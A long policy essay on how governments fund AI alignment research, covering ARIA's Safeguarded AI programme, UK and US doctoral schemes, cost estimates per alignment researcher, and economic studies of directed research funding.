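It is too short for a question that nobody yet knows how to approach. Someone trying to define what it means for a system to have a goal could easily spend the first year finding out that the obvious definitions fail. That would be progress, but it would make a poor demonstration for the Governing Council, and researchers who know this will propose less risky projects. The same department funds long-term research through MURI, and AI Forge could do so too by extending its best projects for two or three years after the first demonstration.

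### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA borrowed much of DARPA's method, including giving programme directors wide freedom to back an idea. One of them, David Dalrymple, designed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to seek mathematical guarantees about what a powerful AI system would do. He thought society should not have to trust such a system just because it had behaved well in tests.

Under the programme's original design, a powerful AI could help balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Experts would first build a mathematical model of the grid and state precisely what must not happen, such as a blackout in a hospital. The AI would then propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the chance of such an outcome was below an agreed limit. Separate software would check the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so people could use the AI's plan without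 trusting the AI. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

The work had three parts. Mathematicians and computer scientists would create the languages and software for writing such models and checking the proofs. Machine-learning researchers would train AI to do most of the writing and proving. Other teams would apply the results to real problems in areas such as energy and healthcare, to show that guarantees were worth paying for. ARIA set aside £18 million for a new laboratory for the machine-learning work.

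ARIA later decided against the laboratory, because general-purpose models had improved so quickly that a specialised organisation to train AI for this task looked unnecessary. It moved its emphasis to the mathematical tools, which people could use with whatever models the companies produced. This change would have been much harder under an ordinary grant scheme, because the agency would have promised the money to a laboratory and its staff for several years. The early results were mostly theory and software, and were still far from a gatekeeper that could be put in charge of a national grid.

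The guarantee also depends on the mathematical model of the grid being right. Engineers can describe a grid quite well, but a chatbot's effect on its users is harder to specify, a problem that also arose when NSF asked applicants to define safety. For now, this limits Safeguarded AI to systems with a narrow job. It is unusual alignment research because, within those limits, it would work even if the AI had bad goals, provided that the AI could act only through plans that had passed the check.

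### If the manager backs the wrong approach

ARIA could fund an approach on which the experts in O'Brien's survey were divided, because one director believed in it. This is the best argument for managed programmes in a field with so much disagreement, but relying on one director's judgment could equally lose £59 million if that judgment is wrong.

Staged funding can reduce the risk of backing the wrong approach. Suppose that four approaches to detecting hidden aims look equally promising, only one of them can work, and fully developing one costs $40 million. A manager who picks one at the start has a 25% chance of success. With another $20 million, the manager could first give each approach $5 million for a year and then develop the one with the best results. The chance of success doubles to 50% if the first year identifies the right approach half the time, but stays at 25% despite the extra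 spending if the first year is no better than a guess.

The value of a manager's power to stop projects depends on how well early results predict a project's eventual success. They predict it well when the task is to defend an image classifier against known attacks. In alignment research they may mislead, because the approach that does best on today's models could fail on more capable ones.

Besides the money lost, students may spend years learning a method that leads nowhere, and other funders may avoid a subject because a large programme already covers it. When the manager leaves, the next one will have ideas of their own. AI Forge is also exposed to changes above the manager. CAISI is now called CAISSI, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its role as the industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research.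 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October 2026 that the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

A government can limit the damage by keeping other sources of money open to people who think the manager is wrong. Britain does this to a degree, since AISI's Alignment Project funds ideas from many disciplines alongside ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. But the two are not fully independent. Yoshua Bengio became scientific director of Safeguarded AI in 2024, advises the Alignment Project, and founded LawZero, which won one of the project's grants. If he is wrong about safety by design, both programmes will have spent money on the mistake, and critics would be most likely to find support from general research grants, whose reviewers have no stake in either programme.

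## Doctoral funding compared with targeted programmes

General doctoral schemes support students for several years, much longer than an AI Forge project. They also train far more people than any alignment programme, but few of the people who run them decide how many students will study alignment. That number depends on what thousands of applicants find interesting and which professors have room for them.

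### How the two main schemes work

UKRI gives much of its doctoral funding for AI to universities through Centres for Doctoral Training. Each centre has a theme, recruits a cohort every year and teaches its students together. In the latest competition, UKRI offered up to £117 million for 10 to 15 centres. Each centre would train five cohorts on four-year doctorates, with the first cohort starting in 2024-25.

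Applicants for centre funding had to persuade UKRI that their theme mattered, so the range of topics began to narrow before any student applied. In April 2023, UKRI shortlisted 32 proposals, on subjects from music to offshore wind (UKRI, 2023). Six had a word such as "safe", "trustworthy", "responsible" or "dependable" in the title, and none had "alignment". Twelve centres won funding. Each chooses its own students, who settle on a thesis topic with a supervisor.

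NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship Program funds individual students rather than research centres. Applicants write a two-page research plan and a three-page personal statement, and panels of scientists judge their potential. NSF says it wants fellows to have the "freedom to pursue their own research ideas", and a fellow can take the money to another university after the first year. NSF lists AI as a subfield in all ten of the major fields it supports, including geosciences and psychology. It does not list safety or alignment as subfields, so someone who wants to study deceptive models has to apply under AI or machine learning and depends on the panel being sympathetic to the topic.

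| | UKRI AI centres | NSF fellowships |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the student | The centre | NSF, on the advice of expert panels |
| Who chooses the topic | Student and supervisor, within the centre's theme | The student, though major changes need NSF's approval |
| Length of support | Four years | Three years, used within five |
| Stipend | At least £21,805 in 2026-27 | $37,000 a year |
| Paid toward fees | £5,238 a year | $16,000 a year |
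| Foreign students | Allowed, up to a limit | Permanent residents only |
| Computing | The grant can often pay for specialist equipment | No allowance |

The British rates come from UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders*. Students in London get at least £23,805, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI increases minimum stipends for PhD students* (2026).

Neither scheme comes with access to the most advanced models. A student who wants to run experiments on one has to find a supervisor with computing credits, apply for time on a national facility, or persuade a company to help. This matters little for theoretical work, but a student who wants to know whether a new training method makes large models more honest may have to settle for testing small ones. AI Forge provides both computing and models.

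The American scheme is large but erratic. In 2025 NSF cut the usual 2,000 or so fellowships to 1,000, then added 500, mostly in fields the Trump administration favours, including AI. In 2026 it made 2,599 awards from almost 14,000 applications, according to Scientific American's *NSF awards record number of coveted Ph.D. fellowships in surprise move*. NSF's own notice, *NSF announces 2026 Graduate Research Fellowship Program award offers*, gives the rounder figure of 2,500. NSF expects to make about 1,500 awards in the next competition.

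Only 103 of the 2026 awards, or 4%, were in AI or machine learning. If 5% of those fellows choose alignment, the 2026 class, the largest in the programme's history, will include about five alignment researchers. Fellows in mathematics or psychology might add a few more.

### A doctoral centre built around safety

A government can narrow the theme of doctoral funding and still let students choose their research questions. Britain did this in 2019, when UKRI funded a Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, led by King's College London with Imperial College London. *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (King's College London, 2019) announced the centre as part of a national round of doctoral centres.

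UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Training the next generation of experts* defines a system as safe "when we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour", and as trustworthy if the average user can have well-placed confidence in it. The centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules explicitly, in something like logic. For example, if a hospital robot's rules are written in a formal language, software can check whether any sequence of its permitted actions breaks the rule "never enter an operating theatre while the red light is on". No comparable check exists for a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training rather than written by people.

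This definition overlaps with alignment but does not cover goal misspecification, where the specification itself is wrong.

The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI (2020) welcomed 11 students in its second year, and it announced 14 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. Fifty-two students attended its 2024 retreat, though some were funded from elsewhere.

The *Theses* page of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI lists ten completed doctorates, and the centre's news pages mention two more. Judging by the titles, one of the twelve is clearly about alignment, Francis Rhys Ward's thesis on defining and measuring deception in AI agents. Two others could reasonably count, Jazon Szabo's on moral uncertainty and AI and Nandi Schoots's on "untangling" neural networks, which sounds like interpretability. The remaining nine cover subjects such as social media algorithms, visual reasoning and the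 kinds of explanation people want from robots. Alignment therefore accounts for between 8% and 25% of the theses.

That is much higher than alignment's share of papers at the main machine-learning conferences, which was about 1% on the strictest reasonable count. A themed centre seems to attract or produce more alignment researchers than a general one. Twelve theses are too few to estimate how many more, and people who already cared about the subject were probably more likely to apply.

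Information on later careers is patchy, but at least one student from a doctoral scheme went on to work funded by a targeted programme. The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI reports that its student Richard Willis took a postdoctoral job on an AISI-funded project about the cooperative behaviour of AI systems.

The centre is still active, but it appears to have stopped funding new students after the 2023 cohort. In 2024 it advertised at least four places for "aligned" students, who join its training but are funded by others (the term is unrelated to AI alignment). In 2025, UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *Apply Now* advertised one such place.

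King's College London bid for a replacement centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI, and UKRI included the bid in its shortlist of 32 in 2023. International Business Times UK's *UK Government Invest £118 Million to Make Britain 'AI match-fit'* does not name King's among the winners. King's now runs a doctoral programme under that name itself, with a wider scope that includes law and the effects of AI on work.

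One of the twelve winners was a safety centre at the University of York, so UKRI hadn't turned against safety as a subject. The centre, SAINTS, plans to train 60 students, twelve a year, according to the university's *Sociology to play lead role in multidisciplinary centre for doctoral training*. Its proposal gives the example of an AI service for cancer screening that has to adapt to new medical knowledge and to how each region treats patients. SAINTS students will study how a hospital can know that the service is still safe after it has changed. They come from law, philosophy, sociology and economics as well as computer science. Some of their work may bear on alignment, but much of it would be needed even if every system had exactly the right goals.

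### What a year of alignment research costs

The amount of alignment research that a doctoral scheme produces is easy to write down:

alignment person-years = students × years × share who choose alignment

A hundred students on four-year doctorates supply 400 person-years of research and training. If 1% of them choose alignment, the field gets 4 person-years. At 5% it gets 20, and at 20% it gets 80.

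At the official minimum rates for 2026-27, a British student's stipend and fees cost £27,043 a year, so funding 100 students for four years would cost £10.8 million. Rates will probably rise, and on the unconfirmed projections in the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Fee and Stipend Levels*, the total would be £11.3 million. But a centre also has to pay for staff, teaching and research expenses. The £117 million averages £9.75 million for each of the twelve centres, and Northumbria University's *Record funding boost enhances Northumbria’s global reputation for AI research and teaching* (2023) puts the university's award at up to £9 million. If a typical centre trains 60 students, as York plans to, UKRI pays about £162,500 per student, or £40,600 a year.

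| Share who choose alignment | Alignment person-years from 100 students | Cost of each, stipend and fees only | Cost of each, at the average cost of a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | £2.7m | £4.1m |
| 5% | 20 | £541,000 | £813,000 |
| 20% | 80 | £135,000 | £203,000 |
| 100% | 400 | £27,000 | £40,600 |

Targeted projects have no official rate for a year's work, so the comparison needs assumptions about team size and project length. The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, which comes to about £150,000 per person-year if it employs three people for one year, or £75,000 if it employs them for two.

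If a targeted grant costs £150,000, general studentships are a cheaper way to fund alignment research only if more than 27% of students choose to work on it. If the grant costs £75,000, the threshold rises to 54%. The theses from King's and Imperial suggest that the share would be below both thresholds even at a doctoral centre focused on AI safety.

American figures support the same conclusion. A fellowship costs NSF $53,000 a year. An AI Forge project that spent its full $1.5 million on five people for a year would cost $300,000 per person, not counting computing costs. More than 18% of fellows would have to work on alignment for the fellowships to cost less per alignment researcher.

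All these figures include the cost of funding students who worked on something other than alignment. At a 5% share, the other 95 students in every 100 might improve cancer screening or make wind farms more efficient, and a ministry that wanted their research anyway gets the alignment work at no extra cost. The £813,000 figure applies only to a ministry considering expanding general doctoral funding to get more alignment research, which would be an expensive way to get it.

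The last row of the table is more interesting. A studentship reserved for alignment costs a fraction of what a year on a targeted project does, under either assumption about the team. Some of this saving is real, because students accept low pay in return for training. The rest comes from what the sum leaves out:

- A doctoral student is a beginner. Students at the King's and Imperial centre also take courses, do a group project and can go on internships, all of which takes time from the thesis.
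- The student needs a supervisor, whose salary mostly comes from somewhere else. A project grant usually buys some of the professor's time. AI Forge requires the project's leader to give it at least 20% of theirs.
- Computing can easily cost more than the stipend, and the studentship may not cover it.
- A person-year says nothing about quality. One good idea from a second-year student could be worth more than an entire project.

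Partners promised the twelve British centres another £110 million in cash or in kind (UKRI, 2023). If those contributions are worth their face value, the total cost is nearly twice the cost to UKRI.

### What doctoral funding does better

The calculation also leaves out work done after graduation, which is unfair to doctoral schemes because their main purpose is to train researchers. Suppose that five of the 100 students write alignment theses and three of them stay in the field for ten years. That adds 30 person-years, more than the students contributed during their doctorates, although a company or another grant has to pay the salaries. The Alignment Project does not pay for training, so it relies on researchers whose training someone else has funded.

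A studentship also lets a student pursue ideas that a programme manager would reject. The student has to convince a supervisor, and perhaps an admissions panel, but nobody checks a year later whether the idea still fits the funder's list of challenges. In 2023 Matt MacDermott, a student at the King's and Imperial centre, shared a best-paper award for work on imperfect recall, the mathematics of decision-makers that forget things they knew. A year or two earlier, it might have been hard to justify funding that work to a minister. The Alignment Project has since funded economists to study when forgetting makes AI systems easier to control.

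The same freedom lets students abandon an outdated plan. UKRI chose the centre's theme in 2019, years before chatbots became widely used, and a strict reading of "symbolic AI" would have excluded them. Students there have still studied whether ChatGPT gives the same answer twice when it writes code, and have run a workshop on language models as decision-makers.

Four years is also long enough to fail once and start again, which a one-year project rarely allows. But people who expect dangerous AI systems before 2030 can object that doctoral training is too slow. A student who starts in autumn 2026 will publish little before 2028, and most of the return comes from a career that begins in 2030. I have no answer to this objection for someone who is confident of such a date. But few finance ministries are that confident, and a government that had stopped training people would be badly placed if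 the problem lasted for decades.

### Students follow supervisors

A more practical limit on doctoral funding is that every student needs a supervisor. UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI's *PhD programme* explains that its two universities are known for their expertise in symbolic AI, which is the subject the centre offers. York likewise built its bid around an existing group of safety engineers. Universities propose the subjects their professors already know, and students choose from those. If few professors work on alignment, few students will, however many studentships the government funds.

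Such a field grows slowly by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has ten alignment supervisors who can each take one new student a year. Filling 100 alignment studentships would take ten years. Ten students would graduate each year from the fourth year onward. If one in ten became a supervisor four years after graduating, the country would gain its first new supervisor in year eight and one more each year after that, before counting supervisors who retire or leave for a company.

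Companies make this worse by hiring the graduates who would otherwise become professors. These graduates may do excellent alignment research there, but they won't supervise doctoral students at a university.

There is little direct evidence on how severe the shortage of supervisors is. O'Brien and colleagues describe a lack of researchers with the right skills, which is not quite the same thing. Students also sometimes move beyond their supervisors' specialities, as the work on ChatGPT shows. A university could easily gauge the shortage by counting the applicants who wanted to study alignment and whom it turned away because it had no supervisor for them.

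If the shortage is real, the quickest remedy is to persuade established academics in other fields to take up alignment. In the example above, five professors of economics or statistics who each took one student a year would immediately raise the country's capacity by half. Targeted grants suit this purpose well, and AISI designed the Alignment Project to attract such academics. More studentships would do little to attract them, because a professor who has never worked on alignment has no particular reason to offer it as a thesis topic.

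### Students on targeted projects

Targeted programmes can also fund doctoral students. AI Forge and the Alignment Project both let universities spend project money on them, and AI Forge's rules cover both stipends and tuition. Students on these projects may do the same daily work as those on fellowships, but the two groups differ in who sets their topics.

A careful professor will hesitate to admit a student for four years on a one-year grant, because the money will run out before the student finishes. A short targeted programme may therefore rely on students whose training other schemes have already funded, and add few new ones.

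The King's and Imperial centre has already tried an arrangement that avoids this. In 2025 it advertised a four-year studentship tied to a research project on involving the public in AI audits. The project determined the subject, auditing AI assistants that help to write articles, and the centre provided training and contact with other students. An alignment programme could do the same by attaching a full studentship to each of its larger grants.

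Funding one four-year doctoral student for each of the Alignment Project's 60 projects would cost only £6.5 million at the minimum British rates. At an average centre's rates it would cost £9.75 million, which is what UKRI pays for one centre. Some of the projects are abroad, where UKRI could not easily pay for students, and not every team would have a good thesis topic. But each project has already passed expert review, and those at universities have an academic who could supervise, so money spent there is least likely to be wasted for lack of supervisors.

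Tying every alignment studentship to a project would take away students' freedom to pursue ideas the funder had not thought of. A government could guard against that by leaving some places open to any alignment topic a student and supervisor agree on, but it would have to accept that some of the resulting theses will not be about alignment.

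## What studies of other sciences show about directing research with money

Comparing applicants who won funding in an alignment call with those who didn't would be only a rough test of what the money added, because funders try to choose the better applicants. Economists studying medicine and defence have avoided this problem by comparing scientists or firms that differed in little except whether they got the money. Their results suggest that reserving money for a topic does change what people work on, but that getting an established scientist to switch topics is expensive and that tightly specified calls can achieve less than broad ones.

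### What it costs to move a scientist

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, gives many grants to scientists who propose their own projects. It also issues targeted calls, some of which set aside roughly $2–3 million for a topic such as childhood brain tumours or treatments for opioid abuse. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used such calls to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work.

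Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. For example, a proposal sent to a call for proposals with money for five grants has a better chance than an equally good one sent to a call with money for two, so winning depends partly on luck. In a summary for general readers, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), he reports that winners published more than losers, and on subjects closer to the aims of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

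Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction by looking at who applied to each funding call. He knew how much each call offered and how closely its aims matched each scientist's earlier work. If scientists apply to calls far from their own subject only when the sums are large, he could infer from their choices how much money makes up for a given change. He estimated that a scientist would want roughly $4 million to take on a project that differed by 30% from earlier work, which is more than any of NIH's common grants provides.

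The exact figure depends on Myers's model of why people apply, and he has expressed the cost in different ways. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, in which a change of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year. The two figures measure different amounts of change, so one can't be used to check the other, but in both versions a modest change of subject is expensive.

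If alignment researchers were as hard to move as biomedical ones, the Alignment Project's £27 million would persuade only about nine typical scientists to make a 30% change. Yet over 800 teams sent in outlines for grants that averaged about £450,000. Part of the explanation must be that the $4 million figure describes a typical scientist, and a call only has to attract those who would move for much less. Changes of 30% are common in Myers's own data, even though NIH rarely pays anything close to $4 million for one.

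Many of the 800 also may not have had to change their work much. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment and staff, but an economist who applies the mathematics of forgetting to AI systems keeps most of the same tools. AISI arranged its agenda by discipline, which probably reduced how much newcomers had to change. That would be a much cheaper way to recruit them than larger grants. However, research close to an applicant's earlier work is also the easiest to relabel as alignment research.

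Myers's 2018 abstract describes the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research as quite similar. The published version is slightly more favourable to targeted research. It finds that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

NIH grants changed what researchers studied, but only for a few years. This gives less reason to hope that one grant will turn an outsider into an alignment researcher, and strengthens the case for regular funding calls.

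Myers also points out that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change fields, because agencies expect their money to produce papers. An alignment programme could try this by paying a statistician's salary for a year of reading, visits and small experiments, with no publication due. AISI's rules did not allow this because they excluded training costs.

### Broad calls and narrow ones

Once a government has reserved money for a subject, it has to decide how precisely to describe the research it wants. In its grant programme for small businesses, the US Air Force ran Conventional competitions for specific products, such as a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. From May 2018, it ran Open competitions alongside them, in which a firm could propose any technology it thought the Air Force might need.

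*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the results of the two types of competition. In both, three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the Air Force funded the highest-scoring proposals until the money ran out. If it could afford four awards, the firms in fourth and fifth place might be almost identical, but only the fourth would get one. The difference in how such firms fare afterwards is a good estimate of the award's effect. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

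The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. Howell and colleagues followed them until January 2023.

| What happened later | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a Conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| A defence contract outside the small-business programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No clear effect (the estimate is 8.6 points less likely) |
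| Venture capital investment | About 12 points more likely | No clear effect |
| A patent | 8.9 points more likely | Less likely, on weak evidence |
| A patent of above-median originality | 7 points more likely | No clear effect |
| More than one further small-business award | No clear effect | More likely, on weak evidence |

The Open awards also cost less, at about $50,000 for three months against $150,000 for nine. They almost certainly helped, but the size of their effect is uncertain. For defence contracts, the reported p-value of 0.019 implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 2 to 21 percentage points.

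The Open competitions attracted different firms, which were more likely to have raised venture capital and to be based near San Francisco, Boston or New York, so better applicants might explain the better results. To test this, Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition before trying an Open one. Among these firms, winning an Open award still raised the chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points. They also found that Conventional awards led to more and better patents when the topic was loose enough to attract varied proposals. In the worst case they considered, hidden differences between firms would account for about half of the gap between the two programmes in defence contracts and venture capital.

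Two of the researchers had ties to the Pentagon. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell was an unpaid government employee for the study. However, the design leaves little room for favouritism, and the code behind the results is public.

The Open competitions were a targeted programme. The Air Force reserved the money for technology it could use, and each applicant had to argue that its product qualified. The study compares a broad reserved call with narrow ones, so it cannot show whether either would beat general funding, although critics of targeted alignment funding might cite it as evidence for leaving researchers alone.

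This complicates the advice to word an alignment call precisely so that applicants cannot relabel existing work. The best compromise is probably to be precise about the problem and leave the method to the applicants. If a call asked for ways to detect when a model deliberately underperforms in tests, a psychologist, a statistician and a computer scientist could each propose a different one. A call for a detector that reads the activity of one layer of a language model would be closer to asking for a replacement for silver paint, because it would narrow the choice of method.

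This distinction may also explain why NIH's targeted calls seem to have worked better than the Air Force's. Childhood brain tumours are a narrow subject, but scientists can work on them using drugs, genetics or better scans. Howell and colleagues make a similar comparison with the US Department of Energy, whose small-business grants did increase innovation and whose topics covered whole areas such as geothermal energy. NIH has moved towards broader calls since Myers's study. For example, NIH (2026) describes a broad new funding announcement for interdisciplinary teams, though it is too early to know whether such announcements will produce better science.

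AI Forge's challenges are much broader than the Air Force's Conventional topics, so the failure of those topics is weak evidence against AI Forge. The greater risk may be what Howell and colleagues call lock-in. Firms that won a Conventional award tended to keep winning small-business awards without selling anything else to the armed forces. A group that becomes expert in DARPA's list of challenges could similarly build its work around the next pitch day. DARPA could watch for this by recording how many winners in each cycle are new.

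### Whether public money displaces private money

*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examined whether public money for defence research displaces companies' own research, using data on industries in many rich countries and on firms in France. The announcements about the Alignment Project cannot show whether this happens in alignment research.

Governments may favour industries that are already growing, so companies might spend more in industries that get more public money even if that money had no effect. The economists therefore used changes in defence budgets, which often have little to do with the prospects of any one industry. For example, many countries spent more on defence research after the attacks of September 2001. If aerospace normally receives half of a country's defence research money and the total rises by €1 billion, the predicted increase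 for aerospace is €500 million, whatever its commercial outlook. The economists used only these predicted changes to estimate how companies respond.

A study of defence research found that public money drew in private money instead of displacing it. According to ITIF (2019), a US think tank, the 2019 version of the study found that a 10% rise in public defence research led companies to spend 4.3% more on research. The published estimate for government-funded research is 5% to 6%. ITIF (2021) reports that each extra dollar of defence research in the United States brought almost 52 cents of private research, while each extra euro in France brought only 10 cents. A finance ministry planning an alignment fund could therefore assume that displacement is avoidable, but it should not count on any particular amount of matching money.

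The percentages cannot be applied directly to alignment, because they come from industries where governments already paid for a large share of the research, and they describe modest changes from that starting point. Raising CAISI's $10 million budget by 10% would cost $1 million. Anthropic alone may spend as much as $960 million a year on computing for safety research, if its spending in the second quarter of 2026 was typical, and a 5% increase in that would be $48 million. It would be unreasonable to expect an extra $1 million for a standards body to produce an increase of that size.

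The reason companies respond to defence money may not apply to alignment research either. A firm that develops a sensor with public support hopes to sell thousands to the armed forces, so it has reason to invest its own money too. Companies have no similar prospect of sales when a university proves a theorem about deceptive models. Procurement rules could create one, for example by requiring the models that governments buy to pass a test for hidden aims. Companies would then have a commercial reason to build on public research into such tests.

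More private research is also not always a benefit in this field. Defence ministries are usually pleased when companies add their own money, whatever they spend it on. But an alignment funder might regret a grant for controlling AI agents if it led a developer to spend twice as much on making those agents more powerful, even though economists would record this as successful crowding in.

### Funding people for longer

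In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. NIH gave him the grant anyway, and he put almost all his effort into the third project. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. He shared a Nobel prize in 2007 for work that grew out of it.

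Capecchi thought he would have lost his funding if the method had not worked in time, and a more cautious scientist would have followed the advice. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether funding that tolerates failure leads to more work like his. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a non-profit that funds scientists rather than projects. HHMI appointed investigators for five years, typically renewed the appointment at least once, and let them change direction at any time. The first review was lenient, and anyone HHMI dropped got two more years of money while they looked for other support. The ordinary NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a defined project, and was hard to renew without results.

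HHMI picks scientists who are already very successful, so Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They gave more weight to the prizewinners whose records most resembled those of the HHMI investigators, and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

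The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group, and 96% more papers that ranked among the 1% most cited. They also published 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations, after adjusting for age, than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. If HHMI had only been good at spotting rising stars, its investigators should have had fewer of these failures. The higher numbers of both successes and failures suggest that they took more risks, as does the larger number of new subjects in their work.

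This is weaker causal evidence than the Air Force study because HHMI did not choose people in a nearly random way. Its panels may have seen promise that does not show up in a publication record. HHMI investigators may also have had more money, better students and more prestige, which can itself attract citations. The study measures the effect of the whole package, so it cannot show whether the length of the appointment, the freedom or the quality of the feedback mattered most.

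Still, AI Forge, with its 12-month projects and final demonstrations, is close to the opposite of HHMI. If the results hold for alignment, a funder that wants new ideas should offer some researchers at least five years of funding, judge them leniently at first, and expect more failures than usual. In its third year, such a programme would be hard to defend before a parliamentary committee, because its failures would be easier to see than its successes.

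It would also depend on choosing the right people. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that allocating existing research resources better among academic scientists would increase output as much as raising total budgets by about 40%. But they find that the gap between what a researcher has and what they could best use is often hard to predict. HHMI could look at ten years of biology papers, while a panel choosing alignment researchers would often have only two or three papers to go on, some of them about models no longer in use.

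None of the four main studies covers doctoral students. Myers attributes the high cost of moving scientists partly to their long specialised training, which suggests that students who have not yet specialised would be cheaper to move. A studentship also offers some of the length and freedom of HHMI funding. But HHMI's investigators typically led groups of 10 to 25 people, and a new doctoral student with few resources and a busy supervisor may not respond to freedom in the same way.

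### Combining short and long grants

The studies suggest that how long funding should last depends on the kind of work. The Air Force got good results from three-month awards, but its firms mostly had a technology already and only needed to show that the armed forces could use it. HHMI's investigators, who had at least five years, were biologists looking for something that might not exist. Alignment research includes both kinds of work. A company with a good tool for monitoring software might adapt it to AI agents within months, but someone trying to define what it means for a model to have a goal could need most of a decade.

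A government could offer both kinds of funding in sequence. With £27 million, the size of the Alignment Project, it could first spend £3 million on giving 50 teams £60,000 each to explore a problem for six months. It could then give the 12 most promising researchers £2 million each over five years. Each would have £400,000 a year, enough for a group of about three people at the higher cost assumed for the Alignment Project. The programme would support far fewer full projects than the 60 that AISI chose. It would therefore suit a government that worried more about missing a major idea than about covering every topic.

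People who expect dangerous AI within a few years would object, as they would to doctoral training, that most of the money would arrive too late. The economic studies cannot settle this disagreement, since none of them covered research that had to meet a deadline.

### How alignment differs from biology and defence

Alignment has few established researchers, so a funder cannot expand the field quickly just by offering more money. If ten good groups each receive twice as much but cannot find new people to hire, they may compete for the same researchers and push up salaries without doing much more research. Reserved funding adds more research when it brings in people from other fields, but then the government must pay the switching cost that Myers measured.

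Computer scientists probably need less money than biologists to change research topics. The rapid growth in safety papers at machine-learning conferences suggests that many researchers moved into safety without being offered $4 million. But they moved mostly to the more popular topics, and a funder might have to pay much more to interest them in multi-agent safety or agent foundations.

Company salaries, however, make machine-learning researchers harder to attract with targeted grants than biologists. A biologist's alternative is usually another grant at a similar salary, while a machine-learning researcher can often join an AI company. Public programmes are unlikely to match what the companies pay, so they have to offer independence, long appointments or the right to publish. A five-year appointment may be worth more to such a researcher than a larger grant for one year, although nobody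 has measured how much more.

Alignment research also differs because it can depend on access to private models. The firms in the Air Force study generally owned the technology they proposed to develop, and HHMI's scientists ran their own laboratories. A university team studying how the most advanced models behave needs a company's permission, which the company could withdraw halfway through the project. If a long grant came without a promise of access for the same period, the team could spend its last three years studying outdated models.

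The most serious obstacle to applying these studies to alignment is that the field has no agreed measure of success. Myers compared publications with the aims of each funding call, and Howell and colleagues counted contracts and patents. In alignment, citation counts could be misleading, because methods that also make AI more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, may well be cited most. A funder could more easily measure whether researchers changed subject, but that achieves little if their new research is poor.

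IFP argues that there is more evidence about the problems of American science than about effective solutions, and wants NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy to set up units that would test different ways of funding research. A future alignment call could include such a test at little extra cost, which would give funders evidence from their own field. Suppose the call receives 100 good proposals and can afford 60. The funder accepts the best 30, rejects the weakest 20, and chooses the other 30 by lot from the 50 in between. Three years later, it compares the share of teams working on alignment among the 30 that won the draw and the 20 that lost.

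If 70% of the teams that won the draw were still in the field, compared with 40% of those that lost, the difference would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A gap of 15 percentage points would fall short with groups of that size, so the funder would have to repeat the draw over several rounds and combine the results. The funder could also assign grant lengths by lot, giving some teams one year and others four, to test whether HHMI's results hold for alignment.
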